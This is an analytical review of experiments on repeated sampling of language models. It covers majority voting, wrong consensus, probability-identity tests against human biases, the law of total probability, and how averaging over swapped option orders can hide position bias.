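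Yet average accuracy rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Voting can lower accuracy by at most 10 points on a question that a model gets right in 10% of calls, but it can raise accuracy by up to 40 points on one that the model gets right in 60%. The average can therefore rise despite many small losses, although the largest loss on a single question was 47 points. Both models also started with low accuracy. Random guessing would score 25%, so Llama had little knowledge for voting to draw on.

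A user could not reliably spot the harmful votes in advance from how much the samples agreed. In the group of questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%. Bahuguna tried a rule that accepts the leading answer if at least six of the first eight samples agree, and otherwise takes the full vote of 64. For Qwen, the rule saved money by using 37% fewer samples but did not improve accuracy, scoring 36.8% against 36.9% for taking the full vote on every question.

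The probabilities inside a single call were no better as a warning that most other calls would give a different answer. When a sampled answer from Qwen differed from the most common one, Qwen still typically gave its chosen letter several hundred million times the probability of the next-best letter. It had already written out its reasoning before choosing a letter, and that reasoning may have settled the answer.

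Current models usually reason at length before they answer, which could change the results of repeated sampling. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used Qwen3 to isolate the effect of reasoning, because its reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the weights. He drew eight samples per question in each mode, from versions with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, on five benchmarks, and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. The table shows the results for the larger version.

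| Benchmark | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.59 | 0.77 |

If wrong answers on GPQA Diamond were spread evenly over the three wrong options, two wrong answers to the same question would match a third of the time. The actual rate is well above that in both modes, and reasoning raised it in all ten comparisons across the two model sizes. The two modes get different questions wrong, so Althoubi also compared them only on questions where both made at least two errors. Reasoning still raised the rate in all nine comparisons with enough data. The tenth, AMC with the larger model, had only seven such questions, so its large jump in the table deserves little weight.

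Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were correct, from 37% to 14% averaged over the ten comparisons. Voting is most likely to produce a wrong answer on these questions. On GPQA Diamond, the smaller model's share fell from 47% to 34%.

The two effects roughly cancelled out on MATH-500. Across a wider set of eight models, voting raised MATH-500 scores by 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. The reasoning models started much closer to 100%, and voting closed about a quarter of the remaining gap for both groups.

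Giving more weight to confident answers didn't help either. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting the votes, with eight models on five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote after he corrected for the number of tests. Weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time.

He suggests that reasoning explains why agreement failed as a guide in Bahuguna's experiment. This can't be the whole explanation, because neither model in that experiment is a reasoning model. His result is compatible with the finding by Hägele and colleagues that longer reasoning goes with more variance, though the two seem to conflict. A model that alternates between the right answer and a single wrong one has high variance, but its wrong answers are always the same.

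### Where a wrong consensus comes from

Larger models can also give the same wrong answer in most of their samples. According to Althoubi, an audit by Kaihua Ding found that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions on which more than 80% of its samples agreed. The exact figure is uncertain, because students on a graduate course collected the data and did not record which version of the model they used.

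Such a consensus could arise in two ways. The model might have a fixed tendency to give a wrong answer to the question, which would be enough to produce a wrong majority across independent calls. Or something specific to one batch might make its samples agree more than a fixed tendency would predict.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used simulations to estimate how much of a model's agreement on wrong answers a fixed preference could explain. For each question, they estimated how often the model gives each answer, leaving out the batch under test. They then simulated batches of independent calls at those frequencies and kept the batches in which a wrong answer won. They compared the winner's average vote share in these simulated batches with its share in real batches where a wrong answer won.

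In Ding's data on three GPT-4.1 models, the fixed preference reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond, but only 59% to 78% on AIME, where the model has to give a number instead of choosing an option. Zhang and colleagues also sampled five open-weight models themselves, using 32 votes per batch, and found that the fixed preference reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both benchmarks.

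The unexplained part for GPT-4.1 may come from differences between prompts, since Ding's 53 students each wrote their own, whereas the open-weight models received a single fixed prompt. For example, the wrong answer B might get 90% of the votes under one prompt and 30% under another, where the right answer wins. B's average share is then 60%, so when B wins in the simulation, it gets about 60% of the votes. In the real batches, B wins only where it gets 90%, so the fixed preference would appear to explain just two thirds of the agreement.

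Zhang and colleagues found that allowing the preference to vary between batches more than accounted for the missing agreement on AIME. That fits the prompt explanation but doesn't establish it, because the GPT-4.1 and open-weight data differ in both the models and the way of sampling. If the preference depends on the prompt, a vote over several wordings might remove a wrong majority, but if it is the same under every prompt, neither more wordings nor more calls will help.

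### Agreement as a filter

Repetition can also help a user decide which answers to discard. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) compared majority voting with discarding answers when runs disagree. He gave four models tools for searching and reading documents, and ran each model ten times on 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one document. From these runs, he estimated the accuracy of a single run, of a majority vote of three, and of a filter that answers only when all three runs agree.

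| Model | Single run | Vote of three | Filter: accuracy when it answers | Filter: share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting raised accuracy by 0 to 2 points. The filter raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the models but only about 1 for Gemini. The filter doesn't correct any answers, though, and its accuracy is measured only on the questions it answers. Out of 100 questions, voting with Claude gives about 82 right answers and 18 wrong, while the filter gives about 54 right and 8 wrong and leaves 38 open. The filter suits a user who can pass the open questions to a person.

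Mehta attributes the small gains from voting to early mistakes. Once a run has taken a wrong step, such as reading the wrong document, its later steps build on that mistake, and other runs often make the same one. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the runs followed at most two different sequences of actions and their most common answer was wrong. A filter lets most of these wrong answers through.

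That range probably overstates the problem, because the scoring compared text strings. He judged about 30% of the apparent errors of this kind on the hardest questions to be correct answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". Part of the filter's success comes from discarding hard questions. After he controlled for difficulty, more consistent behaviour still went with higher accuracy for three of the models, but not for Claude.

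Unanimous errors also appear on simple factual questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions. Each model gave an answer with a confidence score, then answered the question three more times. DeepSeek made nine errors and repeated the mistake in all three extra answers for four of them. Sonnet made eight errors and did so for two.

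These samples are far too small to estimate a rate. Four out of nine is compatible with a true share of about 14% to 79%, and two out of eight with 3% to 65%. They do show that a recent model can repeat a false answer four times in a row.

Agreement was also a weaker guide to whether an answer was right than the model's stated confidence. For DeepSeek, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one 96% of the time. For agreement, the figure was 77%, counting ties as half. The figures for Sonnet were 94% and 79%. Three extra answers allow only four levels of agreement, so many right and wrong answers tie. More samples would reduce the ties but would not reveal an error that the model makes every time.

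### What repeating one question leaves untested

The voting and averaging experiments score each question separately against an answer key. They show that repetition can produce a stable wrong answer, but they can't show whether a model's stable answers to different questions are consistent with each other. They would miss contradictions such as the one Ahn and Yin found in GPT-4's answers. Even a correct majority answer may contradict the model's majority answer to a related question.

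Repeating a prompt also keeps its format fixed, so agreement may partly reflect the format. Althoubi reports that in Ding's audit, shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. Some of the earlier agreement was therefore agreement on an option's position in the list.

Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answer in different ways instead of only repeating one question. They first asked each model for the probability that its answer was correct, then asked again with a paraphrase and with a reversed question, which asked for the probability that the answer was incorrect. If the model is coherent, one minus the probability from the reversed question should match the original probability.

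| Model and new question | Average change in confidence | Answers that crossed the 80% mark |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash, paraphrase | 8.4 points | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash, reversed | 4.3 points | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, paraphrase | 5.3 points | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reversed | 6.6 points | 6.1% |

A user who accepts only answers with at least 80% confidence would therefore change between 4 and 9 decisions in 100 by asking differently. The cause is less clear because the experiment did not repeat the original question to measure how much the scores vary when the question stays the same. DeepSeek ran at a temperature of zero, which limits that variation but does not always remove it. Sonnet ran at its provider's default setting. Some of the change, especially for Sonnet, may be sampling noise that averaging would remove.

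## Experiments that test averaged probabilities against the laws of probability

Experimenters can test judgments for consistency without knowing the correct answers, because probability theory determines how the answers to related questions should fit together. Psychologists designed many of these tests to study people, and their results help explain how an average can stay inconsistent even when the beliefs behind it are coherent.

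### Sums that must equal zero

A probability identity is a sum of probabilities, some added and some subtracted, that always equals zero. Here is one about the weather on a random day:

P(cold) + P(windy) − P(cold and windy) − P(cold or windy) = 0

The first two terms count the days that are both cold and windy twice, and so do the last two. This identity is balanced, with two plus signs and two minus signs. Another has one more plus than minus:

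P(cold) + P(windy but not cold) − P(cold or windy) = 0

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, used such identities to look for a distortion that affects every answer in the same way. If the underlying probability is p, they expect the average answer to be (1 − 2d)p + d, which moves p toward 0.5. With d at 0.1, a probability of 0 becomes 0.1, 1 becomes 0.9, and 0.5 stays the same. The p terms add up to zero in both identities. The four d terms cancel in the balanced identity, but one d is left over in the unbalanced one. In general, an identity with k more plus signs than minus signs leaves kd.

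In the first experiment, 83 people estimated the chances of 12 pairs of weather events in Ireland. In 49% of cases, people rated a combination such as "cloudy and cold" as more likely than one of its parts, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Yet the balanced identity averaged only 0.66 on a 100-point scale. The second experiment tested eight identities with 66 people and nine pairs of events.

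| Surplus of plus signs | Number of identities | Averages, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −3.9 and 3.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 22.5 to 26.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 48.7 and 52.7 |

A shared distortion with d near 0.25 would produce these steps of about 25 points. The paper pools the two averages in the first row into −0.01, which makes the cancellation look more exact than it is. Each average is about three standard errors from zero if its 594 values are independent. Each person supplied nine of those values, so they aren't fully independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

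Costello and Watts conclude that people reason according to probability theory and that random noise causes the biases, but the identities alone don't establish this. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, point out that someone who answered 50% to every question would show a similar pattern, scoring zero on the balanced identities and 50 or 100 points on the others. People's scores rose in steps half that size, so their answers did carry information. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* adds that several identities also fit a model in which people estimate a conjunction as a weighted average of its parts, even though such averaging breaks the laws of probability. Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy probability judgment, the conjunction fallacy, and rationality*, cite experiments that they think the noise account of the conjunction fallacy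 can't explain.

### How coherent beliefs give incoherent averages

*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) explains the pull towards 50% as sensible caution. In its example, a player throwing balls at coconuts at a village fair remembers only one throw, which hit. The player's record is 100%, but that would be a rash estimate of the chance that the next throw hits. In the model, a person adds b imaginary hits and b imaginary misses to the remembered throws before estimating the chance. If b is 1, the estimate becomes 2 out of 3.

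If the person recalls or imagines N cases and the event happens in x of them, the answer is (x + b)/(N + 2b). The average of x is Np, so

mean answer = N/(N + 2b) × p + b/(N + 2b)

When N is 8 and b is 1, this equals 0.8p + 0.1. The table applies the formula to a race that only one runner can win.

| | Underlying probability | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ann wins | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Beth wins | 0.20 | 0.26 |
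| Ann or Beth wins | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The underlying values are coherent, but the mean answers for Ann and Beth add up to 0.60, which is 0.10 too much. As with Model L, the excess may not show in single answers, and averaging more of them doesn't remove it. It would shrink only with a larger N, the number of cases considered within one answer. At 98 cases, it would be 0.01.

If a language model worked like this, its inconsistency would persist even though the values behind its answers were perfectly consistent. A user who knew N and b could recover those values by subtracting 0.1 from each answer and dividing by 0.8. The corrected answers should then also satisfy identities the user had not checked, which makes the explanation testable.

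Checking whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one can't detect this distortion, because the two means, 0.8p + 0.1 and 0.8(1 − p) + 0.1, always do. Model L's answers for rain and no rain total 115, so it must have some other fault.

When N is small, adding imaginary cases usually brings estimates closer to the truth but makes them less consistent. Zhu and colleagues think this is worthwhile for a mind that draws new cases for each question, since its individual answers would rarely be coherent anyway.

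### Noise that averaging doesn't remove

Costello and Watts tell a different story about the same formula. In their probability-plus-noise model, a person counts remembered cases but misreads each one with probability d. A case where the event happened registers correctly with probability 1 − d, and a case where it didn't happen registers as a false "yes" with probability d. The mean answer is

(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d

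This equals the Bayesian sampler's mean if d = b/(N + 2b), which is 0.1 in the race. The errors are random but don't balance out, because if an event happened in 10 of 100 cases, there are 90 chances to misread a "no" and only 10 to misread a "yes". Noise in this model therefore shifts the average, unlike the sampling noise that repeated calls remove.

The two models give different predictions for conditional probabilities. To estimate the chance of frost on an icy day, the person in the noise model takes the cases that registered as icy and counts how many also registered as frosty. All the estimates come from the same misread cases, so on average they still obey the law of total probability:

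P(frosty) = P(icy) × P(frosty if icy) + P(not icy) × P(frosty if not icy)

The Bayesian sampler pulls each conditional probability towards 50% separately, which usually breaks this law. Zhu and colleagues tested four versions of the law on 59 participants, using one pair of rare, closely linked events ("icy" and "frosty") and one pair of common ones ("normal" and "typical"). The sampler predicts positive sums for the rare pair and negative sums for the common pair. Seven of the eight average sums differed reliably from zero in the predicted direction. A second experiment, with 84 people and weakly linked events, couldn't distinguish the two models this way because both predict sums close to zero for such events.

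The sampler also better fit the mean answers of 40 people in the first experiment and 52 in the second. It fit single answers clearly better only when the analysis assumed that people draw few samples. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the noise model would predict the same averages as theirs if it handled conditional probabilities differently. The experiments therefore favour a separate pull on each answer, but they don't show whether caution or misreading causes it.

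### When averaging produces more violations

Averaging can raise the number of violations that an experimenter counts. Costello and Watts discuss an experiment by Nilsson and colleagues, who asked people each question twice. The conjunction fallacy was more common in the averaged answers than in the single answers.

Costello and Watts attribute the rise in conjunction fallacies after averaging to rounding. Suppose a person believes that a conjunction and one of its constituents are equally likely, and answers either 30 or 40 to each question with equal chances. Single answers tie half the time, and the conjunction gets the higher number, which counts as a fallacy, in 25% of cases. Averages of two answers can also be 35, so they tie less often, and the fallacy rate rises to 31%. The rate approaches 50% as more answers are averaged, although the two long-run means are identical. In their simulation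 of the full experiment, the rate rose from 16% to 19%.

This happens only when the underlying probabilities are equal or nearly so. If the conjunction is clearly less likely than its part, averaging more answers reduces the number of violations. The size of a residual is therefore a safer measure of averaging's effect than a count of violations, especially for a model that answers in round numbers.

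### The first tests on language models

Zhu and Griffiths tested the identities on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, all now several generations old. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics and society, such as Greece leaving the European Union. For each pair, they asked for six probabilities separately and told the model to reply with a number only. They ran the questions at temperatures of 0 and 1, with five repeats at 1.

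All four models showed the human pattern. The averages were closest to zero for balanced identities and grew as plus signs increasingly outnumbered minus signs. The larger model in each family deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

Repeated answers also varied most when a model's average answer was near 50%, as people's do. The Bayesian sampler predicts this, because samples from an even chance vary more than samples from a near-certainty. Costello and Watts's original noise model gives every event the same variance, but a version in which the person first draws a new sample of cases and then misreads some of them also predicts the most variation near 50%. Zhu and Griffiths asked no conditional questions, so they couldn't run the test that distinguishes the two models, and they say their data fit both.

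They prefer the Bayesian sampler because next-word prediction can be rewritten as a form of Bayesian inference. That derivation assumes that word order doesn't matter, which they admit may not be true for a language model. Their explanation is a conjecture, but the pattern in the answers doesn't depend on it.

Averaging an identity's residual over 24 pairs can also hide inconsistency. If a model's residual were +0.2 on half of the pairs and −0.2 on the other half, the average would be zero, and more repeats would not change that. A test for persistent inconsistency has to measure the residual on each item before combining the items.

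### The law of total probability in current models

In an October 2026 study, Potash used averaged probabilities to test whether seven existing models give consistent answers when they estimate a probability directly and when they work through possible explanations. The study was prompted by LawZero, an AI safety organisation that wants to build a predictor with this property.

In one of his items, three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. A careful source is right 85% of the time and a careless one 55%, and the prompt lists how many of each source's past reports proved correct. The model has to infer whether one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful. The correct probabilities are:

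| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| The plant will close | 0.307 |
| The Gazette is careful | 0.258 |
| The Gazette is careless | 0.742 |
| The plant will close, if the Gazette is careful | 0.114 |
| The plant will close, if the Gazette is careless | 0.374 |

The last four combine to give the first: 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash put each question to the model in a separate call. He then compared the direct answer with the figure calculated from the other four, which he calls the decomposition. The residual is the difference between the log-odds of the two. If a model answered 0.40 directly and its decomposition was 0.307, the residual would be 0.41.

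Other items concern machine faults, the effect of a treatment, and claims that combine several facts about invented people and companies. Some items state every number, and others use only words such as "usually". The main comparison covers 90 items, and each model answered 1,590 shared prompts.

To separate lasting inconsistency from variation, Potash asked some items in three wordings: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Each item then has three residuals. Let r̄ be their mean, μ the item's lasting residual and σ² the variance between wordings. The mean of three still contains a third of that variance, so on average

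r̄² = μ² + σ²/3

Potash estimates the lasting residual by estimating σ² from the spread within items, subtracting a third of it from the average of r̄², and taking the square root. For an item with residuals of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the mean is 0.3 and the variance is 0.01, so the estimate is about 0.29. Residuals of −0.6, 0.1 and 0.5 average zero, and the estimate is zero. One item is far too little data for a reliable estimate, so he pools 83 cases before taking the root, and reports zero if the difference is negative. Because he squares each item's mean residual before averaging, positive and negative means don't cancel across items.

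| Model | Mean residual | Persistent part (95% interval) | Variation between wordings | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
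| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The mean residual ignores signs and uses one wording of each item. For GPT and Opus, it corresponds to less than 2 percentage points. DeepSeek's persistent part is larger than its mean residual because squaring gives more weight to large errors, and DeepSeek is almost exact on most items but far off on a few.

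The models did best on the artificial items, which state every number and so let them calculate. No model's mean residual on these items was above 0.055. The largest residuals came from verbal descriptions of claims with several linked parts, at 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. On verbal descriptions of machine faults, the same two models had residuals of only 0.08 and 0.11, so turning words into numbers can't be the only difficulty.

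### GLM and Gemini

GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual, 0.26, and nearly the same variation between wordings. Potash concludes that GLM's inconsistency is mostly instability, which averaging several samples would reduce, while Gemini's judgments are inconsistent in a way that asking again can't remove. His estimates imply the following typical residuals (root mean square, in log-odds).

| | Single wording | Average of three wordings | Average of very many |
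|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

If the figures are taken at face value, averaging would remove about four fifths of GLM's typical residual and half of Gemini's. Near the middle of the scale, the remaining residual would be about 7 percentage points for Gemini and 3 for GLM. In a single reply, the two models would look almost equally inconsistent.

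The evidence that GLM and Gemini differ in the persistent part is weak, however. GLM's interval runs from 0 to 0.25 and Gemini's from 0.10 to 0.40. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but a rough calculation from them puts the gap between the squared values at about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. A paired test might be more sensitive because both models answered the same items, but Potash ran paired tests only on the mean residuals, where these two models barely differ.

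The intervals may also be too narrow, because Potash resampled the 83 cases as if they were independent. The cases come from only 57 items. Claims with several parts supply two cases each, and both use the same direct answer, so an unusual direct answer to one of these claims counts twice.

Potash also used each wording only once, so GLM's variation of 0.53 mixes sampling noise with wording effects. Averaging repeated answers to one wording would reduce the noise, but reducing the wording effects would require averaging over several wordings. His claim that averaging several samples would reduce GLM's inconsistency therefore goes further than his data.

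It is unclear whether the persistent part of Gemini's effect would survive a bigger change of wording. The three versions differ by only a few words. They share the records, the answer format and the phrase that introduces each condition, which tells the model to suppose it "additionally" learns something "from a completely reliable check". If this phrase acts as a hint about the answer, the effect appears in all three wordings and counts as persistent. Potash wrote a version that uses "assume" instead but didn't run it. Gemini's 0.28 therefore measures what stays the same across three close paraphrases, and some of it may be a wording effect.

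Even a residual that remained under every wording wouldn't prove that the model lacks coherent views. In the earlier storm example, every call was coherent, but the averages broke the multiplication rule. If power cuts never happened without a storm, the averages would also break the law of total probability, and Potash's separate calls would show a lasting inconsistency.

### Can one correction fix every item?

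Potash found little sign of a bias common to all items. Haiku's direct answers were higher than its decompositions by 0.14 on average, and Gemini's were lower by 0.11, but most of the persistent residual varied from item to item. He infers that no fixed correction could remove it. That is true of adding the same amount to every residual, but a single distortion can produce positive residuals on some items and negative ones on others.

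As an example of the Bayesian sampler, suppose a pump is 90% likely to fail if a part is worn and 10% likely if it isn't, and each answer follows the formula 0.8p + 0.1, where p is the probability being judged.

| Underlying chance that the part is worn | Direct answer for failure | Decomposition | Residual in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.308 | 0.346 | −0.17 |
| 80% | 0.692 | 0.654 | +0.17 |

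The average lean over the two items is zero, so Potash's method would classify the inconsistency as specific to each item, even though undoing one formula would correct both items. His data could be used to test this, because the sampler predicts the sign of each item's residual.

The near-perfect sums he reports for the hidden states don't settle the question, because most of his items have only two hidden states, and the probabilities of two opposites still sum to one when both are pulled towards 50%. Only the machine-fault items have three hidden states, for which the example's formula would give a sum of 1.1.

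Other results do count against a uniform pull towards 50%. Such a pull should distort the answers to items that state every number, but those answers were almost exact. Every model also gave some answers of exactly 0 or 1, between 2.5% and 7.1% of the total, which the sampler can't produce. Some of those answers may follow from logic, since a claim with several parts has no chance of being true if one part is false. A pull towards 50% might still affect the items where a model has to estimate, which is where most of the models had their largest residuals.

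### Which answer to trust

A large residual is a useful sign that a model's direct answer may be inaccurate. Potash compared cases with residuals above 0.5 to cases with residuals at or below 0.1. Direct answers in the first group had 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of those in the second, depending on the model, but the ratios for GPT and Opus rest on only two and four inconsistent cases, respectively.

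The residual doesn't show which answer to correct. Among Gemini's inconsistent cases, the decomposition was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For DeepSeek and Haiku, the direct answer was usually closer. Across all cases, the decomposition beat the direct answer only 39% to 49% of the time, and it lowered the average error for only three models, by at most 0.07.

A user could still report the probability calculated from the decomposition instead of the direct answer. The published numbers would then obey the law of total probability by construction. For most of these models, that would mask the inconsistency without making the forecasts more accurate.

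The treatment items show how a direct answer can be wrong even when all its parts are right. One item describes batteries that technicians charged either slowly or fast, and asks how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if it were charged slowly regardless of its production line. DeepSeek answered 67%, the rate among batteries that had been charged slowly. But technicians had chosen slow charging more often for batteries from the older production line, which were more likely to keep their capacity. DeepSeek's other answers correctly implied 60.5%. GLM made the same kind of mistake about fast charging. Each mistake was one answer to one item, so it could be a one-off error or one that the model makes every time.

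### Longer reasoning

If reasoning worked like drawing more cases in the Bayesian sampler, longer reasoning should bring the answers closer to coherence. Potash found no sign of this. GPT and Opus had the smallest mean residuals and wrote the least reasoning, while DeepSeek wrote more than 30 times as much and had the third smallest. But these models differ in many other ways, and they didn't all run at the same effort setting.

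A comparison within each model avoids that problem. For each item, Potash checked whether the wording that drew more reasoning also gave a smaller residual. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and none was distinguishable from zero. This comparison controls for item difficulty, but it relies on differences in reasoning length that happened to arise between three similar wordings. A direct test would give one model the same items at several effort settings, with enough repeats at each setting to see whether the persistent part of the residual shrinks or only the noise does.

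## Experiments that swap the order of the options

Asking a model to compare two options a hundred times in the same order leaves any order effect in place. Suppose a model picks the first of two hotels 80% of the time, whichever hotel it is. If one hotel, the Alpha, always comes first, the model seems to favour it by four to one. Evaluators therefore run each comparison equally often in both orders and average the results. The model then picks the Alpha 80% of the time when it comes first and 20% when it comes second, for an average of 50%.

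### Two ways to reach 50:50

When results are averaged over both orders, a model that always picks the first option chooses each answer half the time, as does one that picks at random. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) compares the first model to a student who always marks the first answer without reading the question. An examiner who swaps the options on half the papers would record that student as perfectly balanced.

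They found this pattern in models' answers about values. They gave nine models 18 two-option dilemmas, asked for a single letter, and repeated each dilemma 20 times in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 40 calls, even when the options swapped places, so each option got half the votes. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options swapped places and chose the same option in 93% of calls.

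Researchers often summarise such data by how far a model's choices lie from 50:50, on a scale from 0 (always evenly split) to 1 (always the same option), and read a low score as a lack of firm commitment. Opus scored 0.34 and DeepSeek V4-Flash scored 0.06. But on all 18 dilemmas, the letter DeepSeek chose most often was the same in both orders, so the option it chose most often changed when the order was swapped. Won and colleagues call this a position lock, and Opus showed it on 11 of the dilemmas.

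A model that picks A or B at random will sometimes look locked too. With 20 picks per order, it has a 41% chance of a majority for A and the same chance of a majority for B, so both orders will have the same majority letter on about 34% of dilemmas, or six out of 18. Opus and DeepSeek are well above that. Claude Sonnet 5's nine could be due to chance.

A model may favour the letter A or the first place in the list. *GYROval* (2026) describes this as still disputed and cites evidence that the letter matters more, including a preference for "A" across 43 models that persists when evaluators randomise the order. Randomising spreads the favoured letter across the options but doesn't make the model favour it less. In the usual swap, the first option is always labelled A, so averaging the results balances both preferences.

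Checking for a lock needs no extra calls, but it doesn't show the cause. The model may have no preference between the options and choose a default letter, or it may have a preference that its habit of choosing that letter overrides.

### The indifference hypothesis

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue for the first explanation. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot, and to answer only "A" or "B". They usually gave each model the same prompt ten times and pooled the answers from both orders of the options. They then fitted a utility model, which gives each outcome an average value and a spread, and predicts each choice from the difference between the two outcomes' averages, relative to their spreads.

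Mazeika and colleagues argue that because a forced choice has no option for indifference, a model without a preference may always give the same letter. They note that order effects are rarer in larger models and that the remaining effects tend to favour one letter across all of a model's unclear pairs, A for GPT-4o and B for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If so, scoring these pairs as 50:50 records the indifference correctly, and the utility model should fit better when the data include both orders. Across a wide range of models, they found that averaging over orders made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out comparisons, which they call strong evidence for the hypothesis.

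In one of their examples, GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered A in both orders. When the sum was $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when the sum was $1,000, it took the car in both.

This argument appears in an appendix that responds to critics, who had pointed out that option order sometimes affects an answer more than the options do. They concluded that the preferences are weak at best and that simple habits may dominate them. One defence is that the utility model already allows for variation in a model's choices, and order is just one source of it. A habit of picking one letter does look like random variation once answers from both orders are pooled, but the fitted spread then can't distinguish a model that always picks the same letter from one that gives different answers to the same prompt.

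### When a habit outweighs a preference

The rival account is that the order of the options adds a bias to whatever preference the model has. Let d be the preference for X over Y in log-odds, and b the bias towards the option listed first. The log-odds of choosing X are then d + b when X comes first and d − b when it comes second. The table shows how often the model chooses X if b is 3.

| Preference for X (d) | X first | X second | Average | Without the bias |
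|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 98% | 12% | 55% | 73% |
| 2 | 99% | 27% | 63% | 88% |
| 6 | 100% | 95% | 98% | 100% |

In the second row, the model would choose X 73% of the time if position had no effect. But it picks the first option in 98% of calls when X comes first and 88% when X comes second, so it seems to choose by position alone. Averaging the two orders gives 55% for X, which gets the direction right but makes the preference look much weaker than it is.

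This account also predicts that averaging will improve the fit. The utility model has no term for order, so if it is fitted to only one order of a pair, it treats 98% or 12% as a fact about X and Y and predicts other comparisons badly. Averaging the two orders gives 55%, which is at least on the right side of 50%. The fit should improve whether d is 0 or 1, so the improvement that Mazeika and colleagues found is a good reason to average but is not evidence of indifference. It does count against the view that the answers depend only on order, because averaging would then leave every pair at 50:50, with no ranking to predict.

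The car example has the same weakness. Suppose a model's preference for $x over the car is 5 × ln(x/2,456), a formula invented for illustration. The model is indifferent only at $2,456, and its preference for the money is 1 at $3,000, about 7 at $10,000 and −4.5 at $1,000. With a bias of 3 toward A, it would nearly always answer A at $3,000, take the $10,000 and turn down the $1,000, just as GPT-4o did. The letter would usually determine the answer at any sum between about $1,350 and $4,500. That range depends on the strength of the bias as well as on the preferences.

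Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models show more confident preferences across both orders, and they take this as a sign that the models' preferences have become more complete. But a weaker position bias would have the same effect. If d stays at 1 while b falls from 3 to 0, the average rises from 55% to 73% even though the model's preference hasn't changed.

### Tests that could decide

The simplest way to test whether a locked letter expresses indifference is to allow a tie. If it does, the model should choose the tie on the pairs where it was locked and keep its choice on the others. Researchers have run part of this test. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that high-level findings of *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when a model may choose indifference. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "Equal Preference" or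 "Depends" when asked about their preferences, and these neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers.

Forced choices clearly hide a lot of neutral answers. But these totals don't show whether the ties occur in the locked pairs, and a model may answer "Depends" because it is cautious about a moral question, not because it is indifferent. The position of the neutral option can also affect the answer. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that a safety-tuned model chose "unknown" in 92.6% of cases when that option came first and about 95% when it came later. On 7.8% of the items, position alone determined whether the model abstained, although the overall abstention rate hardly changed.

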